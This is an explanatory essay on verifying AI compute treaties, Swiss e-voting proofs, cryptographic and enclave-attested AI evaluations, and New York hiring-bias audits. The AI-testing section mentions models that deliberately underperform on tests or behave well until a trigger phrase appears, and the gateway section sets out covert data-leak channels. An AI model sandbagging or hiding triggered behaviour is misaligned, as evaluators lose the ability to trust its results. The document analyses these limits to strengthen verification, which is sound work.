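If two rival governments agreed to restrict AI development, each would want to know what the other's chips were computing. A power meter can't show this, and neither government would let the other read the data in its data centres. Researchers have proposed that inspectors could count the chips, manufacturers could build monitoring into them, or the two governments could attach devices to the cables that run in and out of each data centre.

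### Counting chips, metering chips and tapping cables

The simplest plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. The counting could begin almost immediately. The *Summary* of the plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that inspectors could check the chips for tampering. MIRI argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that a treaty could work.

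Inspectors could also learn a little about what the chips are computing, without seeing any data, by restricting how much data can leave each group of chips. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The link is fast enough to send text to users but too slow to train a large model together with other groups. Groups that train a model together have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter, which for a model with 400 billion parameters is about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. At one megabyte per second, roughly the rate at which 128 busy chips can write text, a single exchange would take nine days, and training normally takes many thousands of exchanges. However, advances in distributed training could reduce how much data the groups need to exchange.

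Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and the chip's control software can access them. Two other designs would be more secure, but neither has a working prototype. One would scatter about 10,000 small circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of it, and each circuit would count down an allowance as the chip calculates. The other would add a separate monitoring processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The paper cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

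Devices on the cables could go into data centres that already exist. The three methods require different kinds of faith:

| Method | What the inspecting government takes on faith | What the host government takes on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The chips do only permitted work | The inspectors and cameras pick up no secrets |
| Monitoring inside the chips | The chip has no hidden flaw, and nobody has extracted the secret key that signs its reports | The chip sends nothing except the agreed reports |
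| Devices on the cables | No data leaves the building by another route | The machines that later check the data cannot leak it |

All three also depend on there being no large stock of chips that nobody declared.

### A gateway on every cable

Rivals would find it very hard to trust a chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw in a chip's design or manufacture also can't be repaired once the chip is in use.

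Their alternative is a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It relies on the fact that a secret computation is of little use if its results can't get out. Suppose a user has asked a chatbot a question and the answer is on its way out:

1. The answer leaves the chips as a stream of packets, each with a header that says where it is going.
2. A device called a warden overwrites the parts of the header that the sender could have chosen freely, because a cheat could hide a message there. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
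3. A hash processor computes one hash for the contents of each group of packets. It sends the verifier only the hash, through a separate optical fibre.
4. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the hash. The prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the packets and compares the two.
5. The prover stores the packets and the verifier stores the hash.
6. Perhaps months later, the verifier picks that hash and challenges the prover to account for it. The prover sends the question, the answer and its records of the computation to a secure facility, which runs the computation again. If the new output produces the same hash, the record was accurate.

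The verifier never sees the question or the answer.

The two sides must agree on how many packets each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and a 120-token answer is sent just before a 70-token one. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover must produce both questions if that hash is challenged. If each hash covered a month of traffic, the two sides would have very few hashes to store, but checking one would mean repeating a month's work.

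Hashing tokens in very small groups would put the prover's secrets at risk. If a hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens a typical model uses and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could guess a group of about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each hash.

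They also estimate the cost of keeping the records. A data centre with 100,000 chips answering users at full speed would produce at most 1.26 billion gigabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's processors

The only parts of the gateway that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, mainly the splitters. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June working paper from MIRI, explains that the simplest kind of splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It contains no software or electronics, and either side can examine one under a microscope in a laboratory.

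Each of the gateway's processors has somebody watching it:

| Part | What could go wrong | Who would notice, and how |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's hash processor | It sends secrets along with the hashes | The prover, by comparing the hashes with its own |
| The prover's re-timer, which receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace | It changes the hashes | The verifier's hash processor, through a second splitter placed after the re-timer |
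| The warden | It writes values that one side chose as a secret signal | Both sides, by comparing its output with numbers they generated together |

The re-timer is there because the hash processor could send correct hashes and still pass other information to the verifier through their timing or slight changes in the light.

The warden needs random numbers because hackers could hijack connections if its replacement values were predictable. Neither side may choose these numbers alone, so they use a joint coin-flip. For example, the prover's device might pick 0110 and the verifier's 1011. The devices exchange commitments to their numbers before revealing them. The shared number has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. If either side picked at random, the result is random, and the commitments prevent either side from waiting to see the other's number before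 choosing its own. The officials in Merced who each contributed digits to an election audit's seed protected themselves in much the same way.

Britain and Norway tried to build a single instrument that both could trust. With the gateway, each side trusts only its own electronics and monitors what the other side's electronics send. This works only if the splitters and cables are where the plans show them, so people have to inspect them.

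### What 3,200 challenges can show

Rerunning every record would mean repeating everything the data centre did, so the verifier challenges a random sample. By the same calculation as in the 65-ballot election audit, if a share p of the records is false, the chance that k challenges find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 challenges include at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96 per cent. With 1,000 challenges, the chance is 63 per cent. The total number of records hardly affects these figures.

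A treaty, however, would probably limit the amount of computation, not the percentage. If every record represented the same amount of work, 0.1 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips would equal 100 chips running all year. At 10^15 operations per second each and 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would do about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the EU's threshold. In a data centre with a million chips, 0.1 per cent would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. To detect 1.3 × 10^24 operations in the larger data centre with the same confidence, the verifier would have to make 32,000 challenges.

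The formula assumes that the prover can't tell which records the verifier will choose. The gateway helps because the verifier already has the hashes when she chooses. The formula also assumes that rerunning a false record always exposes it. If reruns caught only half of the false records, 3,200 challenges would find one about 80 per cent of the time. Like any check that reruns records, this one can't reveal work that left no records.

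Cankaya argues that checking a sample is enough because a government that stays in a treaty wants to cheat secretly, and the first check that catches it ends the secrecy. An open attacker could keep trying. The argument is reasonable if a failed check is convincing evidence of cheating, but it may not be, because faulty hardware or a software bug can make an honest record fail too. If one honest record in 10,000 failed this way, there would be a 27 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 3,200 checks.

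The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated each failure as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safer. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand how an investigation would proceed. He doesn't propose the procedure, which he regards as partly a political question.

### Three sets of computers in one room

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumed that the reruns would happen in a data centre that all parties trusted, and called that "a tall order". The scheme from Harack and colleagues also needs a jointly verified data centre.

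Cankaya's working paper proposes avoiding this by putting at least three small clusters of computers in a guarded room inside the prover's own data centre. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. Their hardware and software should come from different sources, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. The room's only connection to the outside is a few closely watched fibres.

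When the verifier challenges a record, splitters send the prover's stored data to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, reruns the computation and checks whether the rules allowed it, for example whether the model was on an approved list. The clusters then compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless the results match. This stops the prover from getting a false pass and the verifier from using her cluster to send out secrets, because either one would need the other's cluster to produce the same output.

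The prover clearly fails a challenge if it has no data that matches the hash. If the rerun produces a different output, the prover may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, they release no verdict and the two sides investigate.

Rerunning AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for even their owner to secure fully. Cankaya proposes giving each cluster a small, simple controller. The controller sends the inputs to a fast machine, then compares the result with the prover's claimed output itself. The fast machine never receives the claimed output, so it can't fake a match even if it is compromised.

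### Honest reruns that don't match

An AI model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input, even if everyone is honest and the machines work properly. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models usually pick each token partly at random. The prover can account for this part by recording the random numbers.

Rounding is a harder problem. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 still leaves it at 1,000. But if it first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but one can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.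 The model continues from that token, so the rest of the answer may change too.

A verifier who insisted on an exact match could reject many honest records, but if she accepted small differences, a cheat could use them to carry information out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get out this way. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips at full capacity and every output under the cheat's control, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They consider this by far the largest leak left in their design.

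Cankaya believes that exact reruns are possible if the prover records everything that affects the order of the additions: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a model is answering users, so there should be little to record. The machines in the guarded room could then add the numbers in the same order, even on different chips. He reports having done this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but calls his program an unoptimised proof of concept. Cankaya and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software in 2026 that makes a large model's outputs repeatable, supposedly with very little loss of speed. If other developers adopted something similar, reruns would become much more useful as evidence.

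### What the gateway leaves open

The gateway design is mainly for data centres where finished models answer users. According to Cankaya, to monitor training the verifier would need either a perimeter around everything used for the run or taps on the much faster links between chips. This seriously limits the design's use for enforcing a cap on training compute. Even for inference, the gateway only makes it hard to get a secret computation's results out. It does not stop the computation, and a very short result might still get through. The verifier would therefore need other evidence, such as power readings, that the declared work had kept the chips busy.

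The check also depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that both governments know who enters, inspect the cabling, and use sensors to detect radio signals and sound. They leave this physical monitoring to others, but the hashes would prove very little without it.

The design does not cover undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling declared sites than on finding hidden ones. Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million leading AI chips to a specific company, though it attributed 1.12 million of them to China. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips, because so few firms can make them that inspectors could follow each one from the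 factory. If that worked, governments would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published the design. Their simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. The simulation was ordinary software, and specialised equipment is far faster. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody knows how well the whole arrangement would withstand a determined government. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed, notes at his request that many pieces still need extensive work.

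### A longer procedure with simpler parts

Baker and colleagues think that monitoring built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because it would show most directly what the chips did. Some of the necessary security features are already common, since they also protect customers from hackers. Built-in monitoring would move with the chip and could reduce the need for guards at every building. But governments might have to replace millions of existing chips, and they would still have to trust whoever made the new ones.

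That trust is easier to justify within one country. A regulator and an AI company may both accept a chip from an outside supplier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules when companies cooperate. China would have much more reason to doubt an American chip that reported on Chinese data centres.

For rivals, the gateway seems the better option. It replaces trust in one chip with a longer procedure involving splitters, coin-flips, hashes, reruns and guards. Most of these are much easier to check than a chip with 80 billion transistors, although the rerun machines are still complicated. Somebody also has to understand how the parts fit together, because a badly placed splitter could defeat the system even if every component works. A government can assign its own engineers to this and supply its own machines.

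Members of the public could understand the idea that each side watches the other, but they could not check the wiring or the reruns, and they would have no computers of their own in the guarded room. If both governments wanted to hide something, the third cluster would be the only independent check, and only if neither government controlled it.

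## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware in Swiss voting and AI testing

The gateway scheme needs a guarded room because the owner of a data centre will not let the verifier see its data. The owner could instead keep the data secret and publish a zero-knowledge proof about them. Switzerland uses such proofs to count internet votes, and researchers have proposed them for AI safety tests.

### Shuffling votes that nobody can read

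A Swiss internet voter's computer encrypts her vote before sending it. If officials decrypted the votes as they arrived, they would learn how each person voted, so a series of servers called mixers shuffles the votes first. Each mixer puts them in a new order and encrypts them again, which changes their appearance but not their content. As long as at least one mixer keeps its order secret, nobody can trace a decrypted vote back to a voter.

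A dishonest mixer could use the shuffle to replace some of the votes. To rule this out, each mixer has to prove that it passed on the votes it received. The system represents every possible answer as a small prime number. Suppose four people voted 2, 2, 3 and 7, and an honest mixer passes them on as 3, 7, 2 and 2. Once it has fixed that order with a commitment, it receives a random number, say 10. The first vote that came in gets a weight of 10, the second 100, the third 1,000 and the fourth 10,000, so the weighted total is

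2 × 10 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 1,000 + 7 × 10,000 = 73,220.

Each vote keeps its weight when it moves, so the outgoing total must equal the incoming total. If the mixer had turned the second 2 into a 3, the outgoing total would be 73,320. The real check uses encrypted votes and multiplies powers instead of adding products, but it catches a changed vote for the same reason. The mixer must also keep the order of the weights secret, so it commits to them and proves separately that they are correct.

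This proof covers only what happens after a vote reaches the servers. To check the earlier step, each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible answer. After she votes, the system sends back the code for the answer it received, and she compares it with the code on her sheet.

### A false result that passed the check

In early 2019, Swiss Post was preparing a new version of its voting system, written by the company Scytl. Swiss rules required the source code to be public, and Swiss Post invited hackers worldwide to attack the system. On 12 March, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that a mixer could change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check.

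In their demonstration, Lewis, Pereira and Teague put in the votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 and got out 2, 3, 3 and 7, which changed the winner. The trick was to give the altered vote a weight of zero and move its weight of 100 to the other 2:

2 × 110 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1,000 + 7 × 10,000 = 73,220.

This should have been impossible, because the mixer had already committed to the correct weights. But the Swiss commitments were not ordinary hashes. They used a formula that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. In simplified form, a mixer that wants to commit to a number a picks a random number r and publishes

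H^r × G^a,

where H and G are two very large numbers. The commitment is binding only if the mixer doesn't know how H and G are related. Suppose it knows that G = H^5. It commits to 2 using r = 3, so it publishes H^3 × H^10, or H^13. Later it claims that it had committed to 1 using r = 8. That gives H^8 × H^5, which is also H^13, so the verifier accepts the claim.

In the Swiss code, each mixer made these large numbers itself by raising a fixed number to secret random powers. Anyone who kept the secret powers could cheat, and a verifier could not tell whether the mixer had deleted them. The fix is to derive the numbers from something public, such as the name of the election, with a standard hash function, so that everyone can see that nobody chose them to make cheating possible.

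For this attack, a mixer would have needed the random numbers that voters' computers had used to encrypt the votes. Malware on those computers could have supplied them. Lewis and colleagues also described an attack that didn't require these numbers but worked only with certain election settings.

Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw. Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the program already contained code for choosing the numbers safely but didn't use it. As far as they know, none of the official auditors noticed the flaw, because the code was so convoluted. Scytl had a formal proof of security, but it assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound. Haines and colleagues see no evidence that anyone planted the flaw, though they point out that a saboteur would want one that looked like an accident.

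They also found mistakes in how the system generated random numbers for its proofs. When anyone must be able to check a proof, no single verifier supplies the random number, so the prover computes it by hashing the statement to be proved together with its commitments. The Swiss program left part of the statement out of the hash. A cheating mixer could therefore calculate the "random" number first, then choose that part of the statement to fit, and so "prove" a false decryption. The affected vote would almost certainly have come out as nonsense, so somebody would probably have noticed a problem, but the official check would still have passed.

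### Four years without internet voting

No canton used the system in the national votes of May and October 2019. An older version, which several cantons had already used in binding elections, shared one of the flaws. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*, the government then gave up its plan to make internet voting a regular option for the time being and redesigned the trials.

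Swiss rules that took effect in July 2022 require detailed disclosure about the e-voting system and a permanent bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *E-voting*). Independent experts working for the Chancellery examine the system before use and monitor the trials. Swiss Post began publishing the code and documentation of its new system in 2021, two years before anyone voted with it. During those two years, *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system* (Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, 2022) showed that dishonest authorities could secretly learn how several voters of their choice had voted.

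Trials resumed in June 2023 in three cantons, for a limited part of the electorate. Three more years of checking have found nothing like the 2019 flaw. In July 2026, hackers spent nearly three weeks attacking a copy of the system from 5,479 internet addresses, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). They submitted 85 reports, and Swiss Post confirmed six. The most serious problem could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger the votes. This is encouraging, but attacking a server is different from studying the mathematics, and people found the 2019 flaw by reading the code.

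The system's worst failure since then, which was unrelated to the proofs, came in March 2026, when the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes. The Chancellery blames mistakes in handling the USB sticks that held the code for the electronic ballot box, according to Swissinfo's *Kanton Luzern darf elektronisches Abstimmen testen* (2026). Basel-Stadt suspended internet voting for the rest of the year and dropped a plan to offer it to 30 per cent of its voters, SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports. SRF adds that an association of cryptology researchers had recently had to cancel its own election after losing the code.

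In Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, the canton stresses that Swiss Post's system was not at fault. The political scientist Michael Hermann replies that a good system would make such human errors impossible, and he calls the failure devastating for electronic voting. Proof that the votes had not been changed did little for the people whose votes could not be counted. Other cantons have continued with online voting. According to Blick's *Le vote électronique revient à Neuchâtel*, about 222,000 people, or 3.95 per cent of the electorate, should be eligible to vote online in November 2026.

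### Anyone may check, but few can

Swiss law entitled anyone to examine the 2019 code, run it and publish what they found, but the five people known to have found the flaw in its shuffle proof were all specialists. To get the code officially, researchers also had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last contact with the code's owners about it. Lewis and colleagues instead used a copy that was circulating online.

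Even so, openness helped people who could never have read the code. Specialists decided for themselves whether to examine it, so the authorities could not keep awkward ones away, and they found flaws that the official audits had apparently missed. Their work also protected voters in the Australian state of New South Wales, where an election was already under way using different Scytl software. That code was secret at the time, but it turned out to have some of the same flaws.

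An ordinary Swiss voter can compare the codes on her sheet, but for the rest she relies on someone competent to have studied the program and someone honest to run it on the real votes. Anyone may study the program. According to Swiss Post's *Legal basis*, the cantonal electoral commission is responsible for checking the real votes, while Swiss Post's *About e-voting* also mentions independent election observers. A sceptical voter can therefore choose an expert to examine the program, but not necessarily one to check the votes, which is still more than the Nedap machines offered.

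### Proving a test score without showing the model

An AI company that announces a test score is in much the same position as a mixer. It wants to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it, in this case the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs of test results. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without any contact with the prover.) The neutron test for warheads borrowed its central idea from proofs like these. The procedure is roughly this:

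1. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. Software turns the model into a long list of equations, which all hold only if every step of the model's calculation is right.
3. The company runs the model on a test question in the usual way and keeps the intermediate results.
4. It generates a proof that it has weights that match the hash and turn this question into this answer.
5. It does the same for the other questions, then publishes the questions, answers and proofs.
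6. Anyone can run the checking program on the proofs and mark the answers.

A company that wants to keep the answers secret can add another proof that covers the marking and publish only the score. Outsiders then have to examine the marking program as well.

The proofs are short even though a model's calculation can have billions of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that most systems for large models use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the company claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the company's reply replaces the claim with a new one that covers half as many numbers. After 20 rounds only one value is left, and the verifier checks it against a commitment the company made at the start. If the original total was false, the company has to keep giving false replies that fit the earlier ones, and the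 last value would match only by extraordinary luck.

With a proof like this, an outsider doesn't have to trust the company, its computers or its chipmaker, but she still has to trust that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve and that the software contains no mistake like the ones in Switzerland. Mathematicians have studied those problems for decades, but the software is new, and only specialists can judge whether it has turned a particular model into the right equations.

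### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or interfere with. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements, called attestations, about the software the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave so that a company and an auditor could run a test without showing each other the model or the questions:

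1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the marking program.
2. The enclave starts with software that anyone can inspect, and creates a new encryption key. The hardware signs the key together with a hash of the software.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the public software.
4. The company uses the key to encrypt its model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
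5. The enclave runs the test and calculates a single score.
6. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.

Anyone can check the signature, and this check is much easier to explain than sumcheck. However, a valid signature shows only that it was made with the right key. To believe the signed statement, outsiders must also trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype, and trust that nobody has broken into the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read such hardware's memory or interfere with its computations. An expert can recheck a zero-knowledge proof years later without relying on anyone's word, but rechecking an attestation would not reveal that someone had stolen the key.

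Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers and letting each outsider decide which one to believe. This would suit rival governments, since each could pick a maker it trusts. But every enclave would contain the model and the questions, so a thief would only have to break into one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that for treaties, hardware only needs to reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors expect of their seals. That would protect the result of a test better than it would protect the model, because detecting a theft does not recover the stolen weights.

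### What the two methods cost

The language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It took 46 minutes to prove that the model had calculated a single token correctly, and 2.7 seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists later systems, including DeepProve, zkLLM and zkLLMPoT, that handle much larger models:

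| Method | Parameters | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof (South and colleagues) | 250 thousand | 46 minutes for one token |
| Proof (DeepProve) | 124 million | 174 tokens a minute |
| Proof (zkLLM) | 13 billion | 13 minutes for one pass over a text of 2,048 tokens |
| Proof (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 2 minutes for the main operations in a pass over 512 tokens |
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion, compressed | 110 tokens a minute |

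These results come from different computers and different kinds of proof, so they are only roughly comparable. zkLLMPoT comes closest to an audit because it proves how well a model did on texts that an auditor picked, though only by the measure used in training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions a vendor's blog post that claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but no one has peer-reviewed the claim. If it is right, the vendor's system processes tokens roughly 14 to 20 times as fast as DeepProve, zkLLM and zkLLMPoT.

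At zkLLM's speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about nine days on one chip if each question filled 2,048 tokens. A company could manage that, especially since it can make the proofs in parallel. Proving results would be much harder for tests in which a model works for hours and writes hundreds of thousands of tokens. Making proofs is slow because it uses very large whole numbers, which AI chips handle badly, and because the proof has to account for every intermediate result.

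The enclave was also slow. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype took about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, at a cost of $5.80. An ordinary AI chip did the same work in about eight minutes for 12 cents, roughly a forty-eighth of the price. (The figure of 21.7 in their summary is for the AI chip compared with an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Most of the difference arose because the enclave ran on an ordinary processor. They expect the extra cost to fall to about fivefold with enclaves on AI chips, but they did not test this.

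Model size is the bigger obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B needs about ten times the memory of an H100, and in 2025 an enclave could not span several AI chips. The scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* avoids this problem by running the model outside the enclave and using the enclave only to rerun random parts of the work afterwards. This makes large models practical, but it brings back the limits of sampling and the problem of rounding differences.

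### When a proven score says little about safety

In one test, Schnabl and colleagues gave a model 500 messages from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real people had sent to a chatbot. The model gave toxic replies to 12 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Suppose a company publishes this result for its own model, with a flawless proof or attestation, and an insurer has to decide whether the model is safe to cover.

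The insurer would first want to know what was in the test. Only 1.78 per cent of the messages in ToxicChat are jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine. All nine could have succeeded and the model would still have given only 12 toxic replies in total, so the score is very weak evidence of how it handles people trying to misuse it. A program also labelled the replies as toxic or not, and the proof shows which labels it gave but not whether they were right. The company may even have run twenty tests and published the proof for the best result.

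South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the test behind it. Keeping the test questions private makes the test harder to judge, because the insurer sees only a hash of the questions and has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to have chosen them well.

Both methods can help show that the company sells the model it tested. A customer can demand a proof that an answer came from weights with the published hash, or use an enclave that attests to the hash with every answer. South and colleagues suggest demanding proofs at random, because proving every answer would take too much computation. But the hash of the weights does not cover the filters and hidden instructions that a company adds to its product. Any further training also changes the hash, so the company would have to run the test again.

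The prototype shows how the tested model can behave differently from the one sold, even when everyone is honest. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to fit it into the enclave, and they propose that a company could test a compressed copy and sell the full version. The enclave would attest that one was made from the other. The two versions gave toxic replies about equally often, but on a general knowledge exam the compressed copy scored 51.4 per cent and the full model 58.9, partly because of other differences in the set-up. If the exam had been about making dangerous chemicals, testing the copy would have made the product look safer than it was.

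Finally, the proof covers only 500 messages, and customers will send millions of others. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately do badly on tests. A model could also behave well until a message contains a certain phrase, like the voting machine that waits for an accomplice's signal. If none of the 500 messages contained the phrase, the score would be correct, the proof would be valid and the hash would match that of the model on sale. Testers can reduce this risk by writing messages that look like ordinary use and by examining the model's inner workings, but this takes skill and much more access than either method gives them.

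## New York's bias audits and the newer rules for AI auditors

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of the software they use to screen job applicants. Each result is one percentage divided by another, and anyone can repeat the division from the published figures. If a simple method and public results were enough, outsiders would find these audits easy to accept.

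The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its detailed rules bar employers from using software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the software.

### Dividing one rate by another

In the rules' own example, 1,390 men and 1,181 women apply for jobs, and the software selects 667 of the men and 555 of the women. The selection rates are

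men: 667 / 1,390 = 48.0 per cent

women: 555 / 1,181 = 47.0 per cent.

The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, or 47.0 / 48.0 = 0.979. A ratio of 1 would mean that the software selected women as often as men. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial groups and for each combination of race and sex.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

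The simple calculation can mislead when groups are small. The example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the software selected 7, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a reasonable precaution against chance results, but it means the published audit may omit the smallest groups.

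Missing data can matter more. The example excludes 250 people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, but if 25 of the excluded people were black and the software had rejected them all, the ratio would fall to 0.79. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratios for many of the tools New York employers use could fall below 0.8 once missing data is taken into account.

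For software that gives each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The ratio is still 1 even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

A second auditor could easily redo the division, but she would need the applicants' records to check the counts. Vendors may supply data pooled from several employers, and auditors may leave out some periods if they disclose this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

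### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023 they asked 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

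The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the rest of the job market. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Still, 5 per cent is very low for software that surveys suggest is widespread.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the other 95 per cent did not necessarily break it. The law covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the software's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule the other factors, including human judgement.

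Suppose two employers buy the same program to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight, and work experience and a writing test 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 per cent and work experience 40, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't see either formula, and the second employer could have chosen its weights to escape the law without changing the program.

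Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers gave up the software because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it.

When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, has hidden the audit on an obscure page, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

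Employers also have good reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such cases can cost far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. In a companion study, people at audit firms said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

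Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. We would expect this if employers mainly publish favourable results, though Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove that they do. One employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the study began. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months trying to find every audit. By November 2024 they had 44 reports, covering 116 audits and about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched employers' career pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a proper copy.

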